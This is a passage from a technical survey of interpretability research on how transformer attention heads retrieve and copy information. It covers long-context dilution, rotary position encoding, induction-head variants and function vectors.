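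These are correlations between attention and length. Testing whether dilution causes the errors requires raising the margin and seeing whether the model improves. Bansal and colleagues did this by keeping all keys and values fixed and making 32 small updates to the query matrices, training the model to predict random 128-token spans of the prompt. At 10,000 tokens, attention to the target rose from 12% to 35% and accuracy from 10% to 20%. At 512 tokens, both fell slightly. This method changes the weights, so it isn't in-context learning. Also, the proof that an update raises the margin assumes a loss that identifies the target position, but the loss used in training does not.

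A method that leaves the weights alone is to multiply every attention score by a factor that grows with length, which widens all the margins at once. The difficulty is choosing the factor. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, analyze a simplified model in which the critical factor is $\log n$. With much less, all tokens collapse to a single direction. With much more, each token attends only to itself. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, show that the right factor depends on how the competitors are distributed. If $N(t)$ is the number of positions whose scores lie within $t$ of the highest, counting the highest itself, the critical scale is

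$$\Lambda = \sup_{t>0} \frac{\log N(t)}{t}$$

When all the competing scores are below the top score by the same gap, $\Lambda$ is $\log n$ divided by that gap. When many scores are close to the top one, a larger factor is needed. In Hayase and Karakida's experiments, the best factor for Qwen-7B-Chat on texts longer than its training window grew like $(\log n)^2$ or a little faster, while a GPT-2-sized model trained from scratch learned factors that grew like $(\log n)^{0.4}$ to $(\log n)^{0.5}$. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) likewise attributes the conflicting laws in the literature to the geometry of the competing scores.

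Uniform sharpening also helps the wrong position whenever a head ranks it first. DySCO, the decoding method of Ye and colleagues, is more selective. It uses query-focused retrieval heads, whose ranking of positions holds up better than their attention, to decide which tokens to boost. For each new token, DySCO does the following:

1. It runs the model up to its middle layers and averages the attention of the retrieval heads, which gives every earlier token a relevance score. It smooths these scores over successive steps.
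2. It selects the smallest set of tokens that together hold 95% or 97.5% of the relevance, up to 8,192 tokens.
3. It adds $\log \beta$ to the scores of the selected tokens in every head, then runs the whole model to produce the next token.

Adding $\log \beta$ to a token's attention score multiplies its attention weight by $\beta$ before normalization. In the formula above, the margin over every unselected position becomes $D + \log \beta$, with no change to the model's parameters.

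When Qwen3-8B had to follow a path through a list of connections, DySCO raised its accuracy from 19% to 33% at 16,000 tokens, while uniform sharpening raised it to 25%. Accuracy was 20% when random heads selected the tokens and 23% when DySCO selected them once and never updated the selection, so most of the gain depended on finding the relevant tokens again at each step. At 128,000 tokens, DySCO improved the same model's score by 6.7 points on LongBench v2, a set of multi-step questions about long documents, and by 3.5 points on a test that requires finding one conversation among many similar ones. Random heads helped more on LongBench v2 than on path-following. At 64,000 tokens, the LongBench v2 score was 43.4 with ordinary decoding, 47.0 with random heads and 51.2 with DySCO.

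These results are good evidence that dilution causes some of the errors, but it can't cause all of them. Qwen3-8B scored 57% on path-following at 4,000 tokens, so DySCO recovered only about a third of the loss at 16,000. At 32,000 tokens, DySCO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy only from 1% to 2%, although the larger Qwen3-32B improved from 21% to 33%. One likely reason for the limited recovery is that the selected set can contain thousands of tokens. DySCO favors the correct connection over the unselected text but doesn't separate it from incorrect connections that were also selected.

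### Rotary position encoding

The margin also depends on how the model represents position. Most open models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. It rotates every arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. When a query and key are $s$ tokens apart, pair $i$ contributes

$$|q_i||k_i|\cos(\varphi_i - s\,\omega_i), \qquad \omega_i = \theta^{-2i/d}$$

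to their dot product. Here $\varphi_i$ is the angle between the two arrows before rotation, $d$ is the number of dimensions in the head and $\theta$ is a constant called the base. Only the distance $s$ matters, not the two positions themselves.

A head with 128 dimensions has 64 pairs. The fastest pair turns by one radian per token and completes a circle in just over six tokens, so a match that adds to a key's attention score at one distance subtracts from it when the key is three tokens further away. The slowest pair takes about 54,000 tokens to complete a circle if $\theta$ is 10,000, and about five million if $\theta$ is 1,000,000. Fast pairs help a head attend exactly one token back, but a retrieval head must match the same content at any distance, so it needs pairs that have barely turned.

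Chiang and Yogatama (2025), in *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, tested this on questions about 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. They masked either the 32 fastest or the 32 slowest dimensions in the retrieval heads of three models. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 54% to 53% without the fast dimensions and to 15% without the slow ones. Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 59% to 57% and to under 1%, respectively. Masking only the 16 slowest dimensions did not reduce Llama's accuracy when the answer was in the last document, right before the question, but cut it from 60% to 14% when the answer was in the first. OLMo-2 showed a similar but weaker pattern, while Qwen did equally badly wherever the answer was.

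*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, from June 2026, adds controls to this experiment and also asks whether a larger base stops retrieval heads from forming. It compares four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters:

| Model | Base $\theta$ | Retrieval heads | Share of all heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10,000 | 42 | 4.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 500,000 | 47 | 4.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 500,000 | 87 | 8.5% |
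| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,000,000 | 59 | 7.5% |

The model with the smallest base has the fewest heads, so the table gives no sign that a large base prevents them. The models also differ in training data, tokenizer and architecture, so the table can't show that a larger base produces more heads. Llama-3.1 and OLMo-2 have the same base, yet one has almost twice as many heads as the other.

For the causal test, the model had to find a random five-character passphrase in 4,096 tokens of text from old books. OLMo-2 always succeeded. Zeroing the 16 slowest dimensions in its 30 strongest retrieval heads reduced accuracy to 88.5%, and zeroing the 32 slowest reduced it to 18%. Zeroing 32 random dimensions instead left accuracy at 98%, and zeroing the 16 slowest in other heads from the same layers had no effect. In Qwen2.5-7B, zeroing just the 16 slowest reduced accuracy to 31%. The direction of the effect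 was the same in all five models tested this way, but its size depended heavily on how many of a model's retrieval heads were altered. Altering 30% of them lowered Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy by less than 5 points, while altering all of them lowered it by 97.5 points.

The study concludes that retrieval relies on these dimensions because they encode long-range position. But with OLMo-2's base, none of the 32 slowest dimensions turns by more than about 12 degrees over 4,096 tokens, so they carry very little information about position in this test. They may instead matter because they let the head match content while almost ignoring distance. That would also help explain why developers raise the base to extend a model's context. With a base of 10,000, some of the same 32 dimensions complete a full rotation in about 6,300 tokens, whereas with a base of 500,000 none takes less than about 118,000.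 Most of the experiments stopped at 4,096 tokens, so they can't test this explanation directly.

### Fewer, wider heads

Splitting a layer into many narrow heads could hurt retrieval if a head needs many dimensions to distinguish the right key from many near-matches. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, from October 2026, tests this by training models that differ only in how they divide the same number of attention parameters among heads. At 0.6 billion parameters, each full-attention layer had 16 heads of 128 dimensions, 8 of 256 or 4 of 512. The 3-billion-parameter models had twice as many heads at each width.

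Models with wider heads scored higher on RULER, a benchmark made up mainly of needle tests and similar retrieval tasks. Averaged over lengths from 4,000 to 256,000 tokens, the smaller models scored 31.3, 35.5 and 41.2 as width increased, and the larger ones 35.9, 36.7 and 50.9. Training loss and performance on short tasks barely changed. Each small model had three training runs, with standard deviations of 4 to 8 points, but each large model had only one.

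The extra width seems to help mainly with finding the right position. Two further small models had either wider queries and keys or wider values. The model with 512-dimensional queries and keys and 128-dimensional values scored 37.8. The model with the reverse scored 31.3, the same as with 128 dimensions for all three. The number of retrieval heads stayed about the same across widths, so they made up a larger share of all heads in the wide models.

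Sharper attention doesn't fully explain the advantage. After training on long texts, attention was more diffuse in the model with the narrowest heads, but about equally concentrated in the models with 256 and 512 dimensions, even though those two performed differently. The researchers also repeated the long-text training with the attention matrices frozen. Compared with only rescaling the attention scores, this gained nothing for the narrowest heads, 4.0 points for the middle ones and 7.4 for the widest. Unfreezing the matrices added about two points in every case. Most of the benefit of width therefore came from changes outside these matrices, such as in the embeddings and MLPs, which supply the vectors that the heads compare.

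Some of the apparent effect of head width may come from the number of unrotated dimensions instead. These models rotate only 64 dimensions of each head, whatever its width, so a head with 128 dimensions has 64 unrotated ones and a head with 512 has 448. The rotation uses a base of just 100, so even the slowest pair completes a circle in about 540 tokens. Only the unrotated dimensions can match content consistently over longer distances.

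### Context length and the formation of induction heads

Long contexts may also make the copying circuit harder to learn. Muşat and colleagues trained a minimal two-layer model on prompts that listed $N$ pairs of an item and a label, then repeated one of the items. The model had to produce that item's label. They proved that the time an induction head takes to form grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context makes it take four times as long.

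The reason is closely related to dilution. Before training, each layer simply averages everything it can see.

- **Output weights.** The correct label makes up only about $1/N$ of the average that reaches the output. This is still enough for the model to start copying labels in general, in time proportional to $N$.
- **Matching in the second layer.** This layer relies on the first layer's mark of the preceding item, which before training is only a faint trace, again about $1/N$. The two factors multiply, so the learning signal is proportional to $1/N^2$.
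- **Previous-token attention in the first layer.** This comes last, and quickly, because the rest of the circuit now rewards it.

Taken literally, the result would mean that the circuit takes 4,096 times as long to form when the sequence length grows by a factor of 64, from 4,096 to 262,144 tokens. Large models mostly avoid this problem by training on short texts first. The models in the head-width study were trained on 100 billion tokens in sequences of 4,096, then on only 8 billion in sequences of 262,144, and most of their retrieval heads had formed by the end of the short stage. The long stage had to adapt a working circuit, and the theorem doesn't cover how long that takes.

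Even for the short stage, the theorem is at best a rough guide. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that the items and labels are perfectly distinct vectors, that only the three parameters of the induction circuit can change, and that the query always refers to the last pair. Each prompt also provides only one prediction to learn from, whereas ordinary text provides one at every token. In ordinary text, names and phrases tend to recur within a few sentences, and Muşat and colleagues suggest that this clustering shortens the effective context. That would fit Olsson and colleagues' finding that induction heads appear early in training even with contexts of 8,192 tokens.

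Retrieval heads may continue to form much later, for reasons the theorem doesn't cover. The June 2026 study counted retrieval heads in 45 snapshots of OLMo-2's training. The count stayed near 100 for the first two trillion tokens, then rose to between 300 and 449. This rise came after several hundred times as many tokens as the jump Olsson and colleagues saw. But this is a single training run, and the later counts are far above the 87 that the same study reports for the finished model, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

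## Induction by meaning, structure and function

A literal induction head needs a repeated token, however long the prompt, and many useful patterns don't contain one. For example, a French word and its English translation may share no tokens, and two examples of a rule may share only the rule. Researchers have found attention heads that handle such patterns and have named most of them after the induction head, including concept, semantic, symbolic and function induction heads.

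"Induction" may describe only a behaviour, in which the model finds an earlier case that resembles the current one and reuses what went with it. Or it may refer to the two-layer circuit, in which one head marks each position with the preceding token and a later head uses those marks as keys. The variants differ in whether they change the matching, the copying or both.

### Copying a whole word

If a tokenizer splits "windowpane" into "window", "p" and "ane", a literal induction head copies it in three steps. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy a whole word at once.

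Their test prompt consists of random tokens followed by a name of several tokens, then a line break and the same random tokens again. The model should now produce the name. A corrupted prompt has different tokens in the first half, so there is nothing to copy. They run the model on the corrupted prompt but transplant one head's output from the clean run, at the last random token before the name should begin. The head's score is the resulting rise in the probability of the name's second token, $c_2$, averaged over a set $C$ of 1,024 names:

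$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\Big[P(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted, head patched}) - P(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted})\Big]$$

The first token would do little to distinguish the two kinds of head, because both would raise its probability. But a head that copies one token at a time would not be expected to carry information about the second token yet. For comparison, a token-copying score measures how much the probability of the first token rises when random tokens replace the name.

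The top concept head in Llama-2-7B raises the probability of the second token by only 0.0011 (about 0.1 percentage points), roughly ten times the effect of the next head. Small effects are expected when one head's output changes and the rest of the prompt contains nothing to copy, so the score is useful mainly for ranking heads. In a control, the largest effect on the second of several *random* tokens was at most a third as large, which supports the idea that these heads copy meaningful units.

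The two kinds of head also attend to different places. Just before "windowpane" is repeated, token heads attend to the earlier "window" and concept heads to the earlier "ane", the first position where the whole word is available to the model. In Llama-2-7B, a head's concept-copying score correlates at 0.44 with its attention to the last token of the coming word, and its token-copying score correlates at 0.63 with its attention to the next token. A few heads do both.

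To test whether models need these heads, Feucht and colleagues gave four models a list of ten words followed by nine translations, and scored their predictions of the first token of the tenth. In other versions of the task, the translations were replaced by synonyms, antonyms, capitalized words, or exact copies of English words or random tokens. In Llama-2-7B, ablating the concept heads harmed translation, synonyms and antonyms but not verbatim copying. Ablating the token heads destroyed the copying of random tokens but left the other tasks almost intact. The copying of English words survived both ablations, presumably because either kind of head can do it. Since each ablation spared the tasks that the other damaged, the results can't be explained just by some tasks being more fragile.

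Ablating 32 token heads, about 3% of the total, also changed how Llama-2-7B copied a sentence. The model changed "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines" and rearranged the ending, but kept most of the meaning. Llama-3-8B, asked to copy a loop that collects every second item of a list, rewrote it as an equivalent one-line expression. It was the only one of the four models to write a correct alternative. Feucht and colleagues compare this to deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which a patient might read "canary" as "parrot".

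The separation was weaker in some other models. In OLMo-2-7B, ablating concept heads also harmed nonsense copying. In Pythia-6.9B, ablating token heads also harmed translation, synonyms and antonyms, and the model's paraphrases lost much of the original meaning. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation for this, but suggest that the two kinds of copying may still be partly fused in Pythia, which was trained on only 0.3 trillion tokens, while the others were trained on at least 2 trillion. OLMo-2's training history gives this some support, because several of its top concept heads had high token-copying scores earlier in training. The pattern is less clear in Pythia's history.

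The concept heads seem to copy information that is largely independent of language. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of the top 80 concept heads while Llama-2-7B was translating "child" from Spanish to Italian, and transplanted them into a prompt translating another word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then wrote "child" in Chinese. For some language pairs, transplanting the outputs of function-vector heads, which carry the task, changed the language of the answer but not the word being translated.

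The heads' weights provide similar evidence. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) multiplied the value and output matrices of each of the 80 concept heads, summed the products and applied the result to the model's internal vectors as a filter. This filter raised accuracy on capital-city arithmetic, such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing, from 47% to 80%. A filter made from token heads worked better for changes in spelling, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. For comparatives and superlatives, however, neither filter did better than one made from all the model's heads.

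So the copying operation clearly differs from that of the two-layer circuit, but the matching may be the same. In the translation task, the model has just read "10." and the word it needs also follows a "10.", so matching on ordinary tokens can find it. But a concept head attends to the last token of that word, which may be several tokens after the "10.". For the same circuit to work, an earlier head would have to store information about what preceded the whole word at the word's last token. One could look for that head by changing only the number before the French word, then patching earlier heads one at a time to see which restores the concept head's attention.

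### Supplying a related word

*Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes semantic induction heads, which attend to one word of a related pair and raise the logit of the other. For example, a head that attends to "pen" might raise the logit of "writing", because a pen is used for writing.

To measure this, Ren and colleagues took cases in which a head gave one word of a pair at least 2.2 times as much attention as any other token. They calculated what share of the head's boost to earlier tokens went to the other word. In InternLM2-1.8B, the highest scores were close to 0.3 for subjects and objects paired with their verbs, but below 0.1 when the text's tenth token replaced the second word. Each of seven further relations, such as "part of" and "used for", involved 5 to 15 of the model's 384 heads. This tenth-token baseline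 doesn't control for distance. Subjects and objects tend to be near their verbs, so a head that boosts any nearby word could also score well.

Ren and colleagues also trained a 20-layer model and tracked how it learned to use demonstrations. It began to follow the format of the examples after about 1.6 billion tokens and to give the right labels after about 4 billion. Some semantic induction heads started to develop at around 4 billion tokens, and others from the start of training. Ren and colleagues infer that these heads play a crucial role in in-context learning, but they did no ablations, so the evidence is again only that the timing coincides.

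The definition of these heads doesn't require matching, so a head qualifies regardless of why it attended to "pen". It also adds an associated word instead of copying one that came next. "Induction" is therefore at most a loose description. A stricter test would keep the words and their distances fixed, change which words are described as related, and check whether the head's output changes accordingly.

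### Matching on a longer history

Sometimes a token recurs with different successors. If a text mentions both San Antonio and San Francisco, an induction head at the next "San" has two earlier successors it could attend to. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* studies this problem in the Qwen2.5 family, using synthetic sequences designed to be ambiguous in this way.

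The simpler sequences arrange eight random tokens in four different orders, called chunks. Each chunk is repeated eight times, and the chunks are shuffled. A token can therefore have several successors, and the right one depends on the current chunk. In the harder sequences, the chunks also occur in repeating orders. Some induction heads, mostly in early layers, attend to all earlier successors about equally. Others, in later layers, come to attend to the successor in the right kind of chunk as the prompt goes on. The researchers checked this on 16 ordinary English passages, each in two versions. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, a late head favoured "Antonio" when the text had just mentioned the Alamo, while an early head divided its attention almost equally.

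For the simpler sequences, matching more tokens is usually enough. Two consecutive tokens from one chunk also occur together, in the same order, in at least one of the other three chunks about a third of the time, but three consecutive tokens do so only about 5% of the time. A head that compares the last three tokens would therefore nearly always find the right kind of chunk, except near the start of a new one.

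The longer history comes from heads in earlier layers. Simple classifiers trained on each head's output could tell whether the current chunk was the same as the one before, with accuracy above 90% for several heads. One of these heads, in layer 13 of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, always attends exactly one token back, like an ordinary previous-token head. When it was ablated, the next layer's induction head still attended mainly to successors but almost completely lost its ability to choose the right one. If the ablated head acted only as a previous-token head, the induction head should have stopped finding successors at all.

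Other heads must therefore be able to supply the mark of the preceding token, while this head supplies information from further back. It can do this because the position it reads already holds information that earlier heads brought from still earlier tokens. A chain of heads that each look back one token can therefore build a mark that covers several tokens.

This is the clearest case of a shared circuit, because the mark covers more tokens but the matching and copying work as before. Only the 3-billion-parameter model stayed above chance without its induction heads, which leaves some doubt. The test used to select those heads, a random sequence repeated once, might miss heads that respond only to more complex repetition. One could ablate all the known induction heads, run the model on the chunked sequences, and look for remaining heads that attend to the right successors. If ablating those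 too brought the model down to chance, it would no longer be an exception.

### Rules over variables

Literal induction can't find the answer when the examples share no tokens except separators, even if it uses longer matches. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3.1-70B on three-line prompts such as "iac ^ ilege ^ iac", "ptest ^ yi ^ ptest", "ks ^ ixe ^". The correct answer here is "ks", because the rule is ABA. Other prompts follow the rule ABB. The model was right 95% of the time after two examples.

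Yang and colleagues propose that it solves the task in three stages:

1. **Tokens become variables.** In early layers, symbol abstraction heads at the third item of each example attend to the earlier item that is identical. They copy that item's place in the example, not the token itself. The second "iac" thus acquires a mark that amounts to "A".
2. **The model predicts a variable.** In middle layers, symbolic induction heads at the end of the prompt attend to the third items of the earlier examples and copy their variable.
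3. **The variable becomes a token.** In later layers, further heads use the variable to find the corresponding item in the unfinished example, "ks", and copy it. Yang and colleagues call these retrieval heads as well, but they identified them by patching, not with a needle test.

To distinguish heads that carry variables from heads that carry tokens, they used pairs of prompts with different rules but the same answer. In one prompt, the rule is ABA and the unfinished example is "ks ^ ixe ^", so the answer is "ks". In the other, the rule is ABB and the example is "ixe ^ ks ^", so the answer is also "ks". Transplanting a head that carries the token "ks" from the second prompt to the first should change nothing, but transplanting one that carries the variable B should make the first prompt yield "ixe". They found heads that carry variables where the account predicts, in early layers at the third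 items and in middle layers at the end of the prompt.

The model also relies on these heads to answer correctly. Ablating any of the three groups, starting with the strongest heads, quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. Starting with the weakest heads in the same layers had this effect only after almost all heads were gone. The abstraction is imperfect, since the heads' outputs still contain traces of the particular tokens, but a classifier trained to identify the rule from the outputs of the first two groups was more than 98% accurate on prompts with entirely different tokens.

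These heads are named after the middle stage, but it is doubtful that they are induction heads in the stricter sense. Across the model's heads, the symbolic induction score correlates at only 0.11 with the prefix-matching score, compared with 0.86 for a measure of how much each head contributes to function vectors. This shows that symbolic and literal induction use different heads, but the operation could still be the same, because the prefix-matching test uses random tokens and contains no variables to match.

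Yang and colleagues found that the queries and keys of these heads mostly encode an item's position within its example. The heads may therefore find the third position in each earlier example and copy the variable there. Induction over variables would instead look for an earlier "A, B" and copy the variable that came next. The task can't distinguish the two explanations, because every example starts with A and B and has three items. Examples of varying length could distinguish them if the same run of variables occurred at different positions.

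The three stages appeared in nine models from the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families, and in two other tasks, letter-string analogies and word analogies. GPT-2 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters did poorly on ABA and ABB and had no robust symbol abstraction heads. Size alone is unlikely to be the reason, since *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) reports that even a two-layer model can learn to complete abstract templates if trained on them.

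However, a small model can learn the task with a different circuit. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained models with the smallest GPT-2 architecture from scratch on ABA and ABB. Three heads in the first layer became symbol abstraction heads, but no symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads formed. Instead, the model holds the two items of the unfinished example in separate parts of the residual stream at the final position. Over successive layers, it rotates them according to the rule until the correct one is in the part that determines the output.

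Li and Webb also tested whether a model represents the rule independently of the tokens. At the third item of the example, they subtracted the average vector for one rule and added the average for the other. They then measured the flip rate, the share of prompts on which the model gives the other rule's answer. It was near 0% for models trained on 200 distinct prompts and 100% for those trained on 100,000. It also reached 100% in a network with only MLP layers and no attention.

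A similar result appeared on a task that is essentially literal induction, in which the model reads "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" and must answer "tall". In both the transformer and the attention-free network, swapping an abstract marker that links each name to its attribute changed the answer every time. The prompts always had five tokens, so the attention-free network could use separate weights for each position instead of searching, which wouldn't work for text of arbitrary length. Still, the result means that neither a correct answer nor a successful intervention on an abstract variable is enough to identify the circuit.

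### Reusing an operation

In the most abstract case, the model carries over an operation from the earlier examples. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave models sums that were all one too high, such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, followed by 3+3=. A model that applies the pattern answers 7. They evaluated six models on larger numbers and kept the required answer out of the examples. All six could do the task to some extent and improved with more examples. Llama-3-8B and Phi-4 were nearly perfect with eight examples.

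Ye and colleagues traced the mechanism in Gemma-2-9B by patching activations between a prompt whose example sums were shifted by +1 and one with correct sums. Three groups of attention heads accounted for most of the difference. At each shifted answer, previous-token heads attend to the "=" just before it. The researchers suggest that the model has already computed the ordinary sum at that "=", so these heads can register the discrepancy. At the final "=", function induction heads attend to the earlier answers and carry the "+1" forward. Consolidation heads in the last two layers then help finalize the output.

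With 16 examples, the model got 86% of the shifted sums right. When Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of six function induction heads, accuracy fell to zero and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Doing the same to six random heads had little effect. The researchers call this an ablation, but the replacement outputs came from the prompt with correct sums, so the heads were carrying information from ordinary addition. This may partly explain why the model returned to ordinary addition so completely.

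Each head contributes only part of the "+1" operation. Ye and colleagues added the output of individual heads while the model processed a prompt that only asks it to repeat a digit $x$. One head promoted $x+1$ as the answer, another promoted all digits above $x$, a third suppressed $x$, and a fourth suppressed $x-1$. The combined output of nine heads produced a clear "+1".

The same six heads contribute to other tasks that change a familiar answer, including sums that are off by two, multiple-choice questions with every answer shifted by one letter, and a cipher that shifts letters along the alphabet. They also help with addition in base 8, but there the model has to learn when to make a change as well as what to change. With 32 examples, it mostly failed to do this:

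| Base-8 sum | Ordinary decimal answer | Digits to change | Changed the right digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60+16=76 | 76 | None | 93% |
| 13+35=50 | 48 | Both | 16% |
| 25+16=43 | 41 | Last only | 14% |

In the second and third cases, the model usually gave the decimal answer unchanged.

Function induction heads seem to be different from the heads that Yang and colleagues found. In Llama-2-7B, the function induction heads are in layers 29 to 31, while the heads known to produce function vectors come before layer 20. A late position makes sense for this task because the model must compute the sum before it can add one to it.

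The attention pattern is the same as a literal induction head's. When the current token is "=", the head attends to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of "=". Like the two-layer circuit, this circuit also contains previous-token heads, but Ye and colleagues found that they feed into the later head's values, not its keys. They therefore determine what the later head copies instead of where it attends.

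The usual connection through the keys may also exist. Every answer follows "=" in both prompts, so any information about the preceding token in the answers' keys would be identical in the two runs, and patching between them could not reveal the connection. Replacing "=" with another symbol in half of the examples would test for it. If the function induction heads then stopped attending to the answers in those examples, they would be using literal induction to find the answers and would differ from ordinary induction heads only in what they copy.

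## Function vectors: the demonstrated task as a direction in activation space

The heads that carry "+1" from one sum to the next transmit an operation rather than a token. Two papers from October 2023 had already described a more general case, in which a single vector makes a model perform a demonstrated task on a new input. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) took its vector from the residual stream. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) built one from the outputs of a few attention heads and called it a function vector. Most later work uses the attention-head version.

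Hendel and colleagues ran the simpler of the two experiments. They gave a model demonstrations such as "France → Paris", then a dummy query and an arrow, and saved the residual stream at that last arrow after an intermediate layer. They used a dummy query to keep the real question out of the saved vector. Next they ran the model on a prompt containing only a new country and an arrow, and replaced the residual stream at the arrow with the saved vector. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, then named the right capital 72% of the time. Accuracy was 19% without the vector and 80% with the demonstrations in the prompt. Across 18 tasks and seven models, the vector preserved roughly 80% to 90% of ordinary few-shot accuracy.

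The vector can also override demonstrations. When the prompt paired verbs with their past tense but the inserted vector came from a task about "-ing" forms, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. In two other conflicts between prompt and vector, its output matched the vector's task 77% and 78% of the time. Hendel and colleagues conclude that the later layers rely mainly on the vector and make little use of the demonstrations. However, overwriting the residual stream also erases any information from the demonstrations already stored at that position, so the test shows only that later layers do not retrieve it again.

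### Building the vector from attention heads

Overwriting the whole stream doesn't reveal how the task information got there, so Todd and colleagues searched for the attention heads that bring it to the last token. For the country-to-capital task, their procedure works like this:

1. **Average each head's output.** They collect a set $P_t$ of prompts that list countries with their capitals and end with a new country, and keep only the prompts that the model answers correctly. For each head $j$, they average its output $a_j$ at the last token:
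$$\bar a_j^{\,t} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_j(p)$$
2. **Insert the average into a shuffled prompt.** They shuffle the capitals, so that France might go with Tokyo and Japan with Cairo. On a shuffled prompt $\tilde p$, they replace one head's output with its average and measure how far the probability of the right answer $y$ recovers:
$$P(y \mid \tilde p,\ a_j := \bar a_j^{\,t}) - P(y \mid \tilde p)$$
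3. **Rank the heads.** The average of this difference over many prompts and tasks is the head's FV score. The heads with the highest scores are the FV heads. Todd and colleagues used the top 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads and the top 100 of the 5,120 in Llama 2 70B.
4. **Sum their averages.** With $\mathcal{A}$ as the set of FV heads, the function vector for the task is
$$v_t = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a_j^{\,t}$$
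5. **Add the sum to a prompt with no demonstrations.** The prompt holds just a country, and the vector goes into the residual stream at its last token, about a third of the way through the layers: $h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + v_t$.

The same heads serve every task, and only their average outputs differ. With the country-to-capital vector, GPT-J named the right capital for 83.2% of the countries it gets right with ten demonstrations, so the figure measures how much of its few-shot performance the vector reproduces. The corresponding ratio for Hendel and colleagues' vector is 72/80, or 90%, but the two papers used different test data.

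Todd and colleagues report these average accuracies over six tasks, which also include antonyms, translation into French and plurals:

| Model | Shuffled demonstrations | Shuffled, with vector | No demonstrations | None, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

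The shuffled prompts still show the model the layout and the kind of answer expected, which probably explains why the vector works so much better with them. Results without demonstrations vary a lot by task. In GPT-J, the vector for past-tense verbs succeeded only 19.7% of the time.

The choice of heads matters. For antonyms, adding the average of the entire residual stream instead of the FV heads' outputs gave at most about 24% in GPT-J, half of what the function vector achieved. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) finds suitable heads in GPT-J without patching, by measuring how far their outputs on a task deviate from their predicted average behaviour. This takes one run of the model per prompt and no shuffled prompts.

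*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reproduced the main findings in Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, but in Gemma 3 it could not get function vectors to induce a task without demonstrations.

### Why this is not copying

FV heads attend mainly to the answers in the demonstrations, which is where an induction head would attend after the separator. An induction head would then raise the logits of the cities it found there, which would not help with Kenya unless Nairobi were among them. In the test without demonstrations, there are no answers to copy. The function vector is an average over prompts with many different countries, so it cannot hold the answer for any particular one. The model must get the country from the prompt and the capital from its weights.

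The vector could work simply by making all capital cities more likely, leaving the country to determine which one the model outputs. Some evidence supports this. When Todd and colleagues converted the country-to-capital vector directly into token scores, the top five tokens were Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid. They then constructed a different vector that gives the same scores to the top 100 tokens. It achieved 58.1% accuracy on country-to-capital, compared with 83.2% for the original, so favouring the right type of word may account for a good part of the effect on this task. For antonyms, however, the same substitution reduced accuracy from 48.2% to 4.8%.

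Antonyms also rule out the explanation that the vector is a fixed offset between word representations, like the one in the capital-city arithmetic described earlier. If adding $v$ to "big" gives "small", and adding $v$ to "small" gives "big", then $2v = 0$ and the two words have the same representation. A function vector does work in both directions, so later layers must do something other than addition with it. It also has almost no effect when the researchers add it in the last layers. A fixed offset would still work there, but a vector that later layers have to process would not, because too few layers remain.

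Todd and colleagues also tested the vectors on prompts written as ordinary sentences instead of lists of examples. GPT-J completed "When I think of the word *x*, it usually means" with an antonym 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7% of the time with it. Given "When you think of Netherlands," the model continued with tulips and windmills on its own, and with Amsterdam when the country-to-capital vector was added. The French vector sometimes made the model translate the rest of the sentence as well, so its effect isn't limited to the one-word task it came from.

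Some vectors even combine by arithmetic. One task is to read a list of countries and name the capital of the last. Todd and colleagues built a vector for this from three others:

$$v_{\text{last, capital}} = v_{\text{last, copy}} + v_{\text{first, capital}} - v_{\text{first, copy}}$$

This gave 60% accuracy, compared with 15% for a vector extracted from demonstrations of the task itself and 32% for ordinary ten-shot prompting. For translating the last word into French, the same method gave only 6%, compared with 45% for ten-shot prompting. The model may use separate mechanisms to choose a word and to transform it, which two vectors can trigger together, but evidently not for every transformation.

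### How information from the demonstrations is assembled

The model computes a function vector from the whole prompt. In the simplest account, it encodes each demonstration separately, at the position of its answer, and the FV heads then collect these encodings. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this account is sufficient in Gemma-2 2B.

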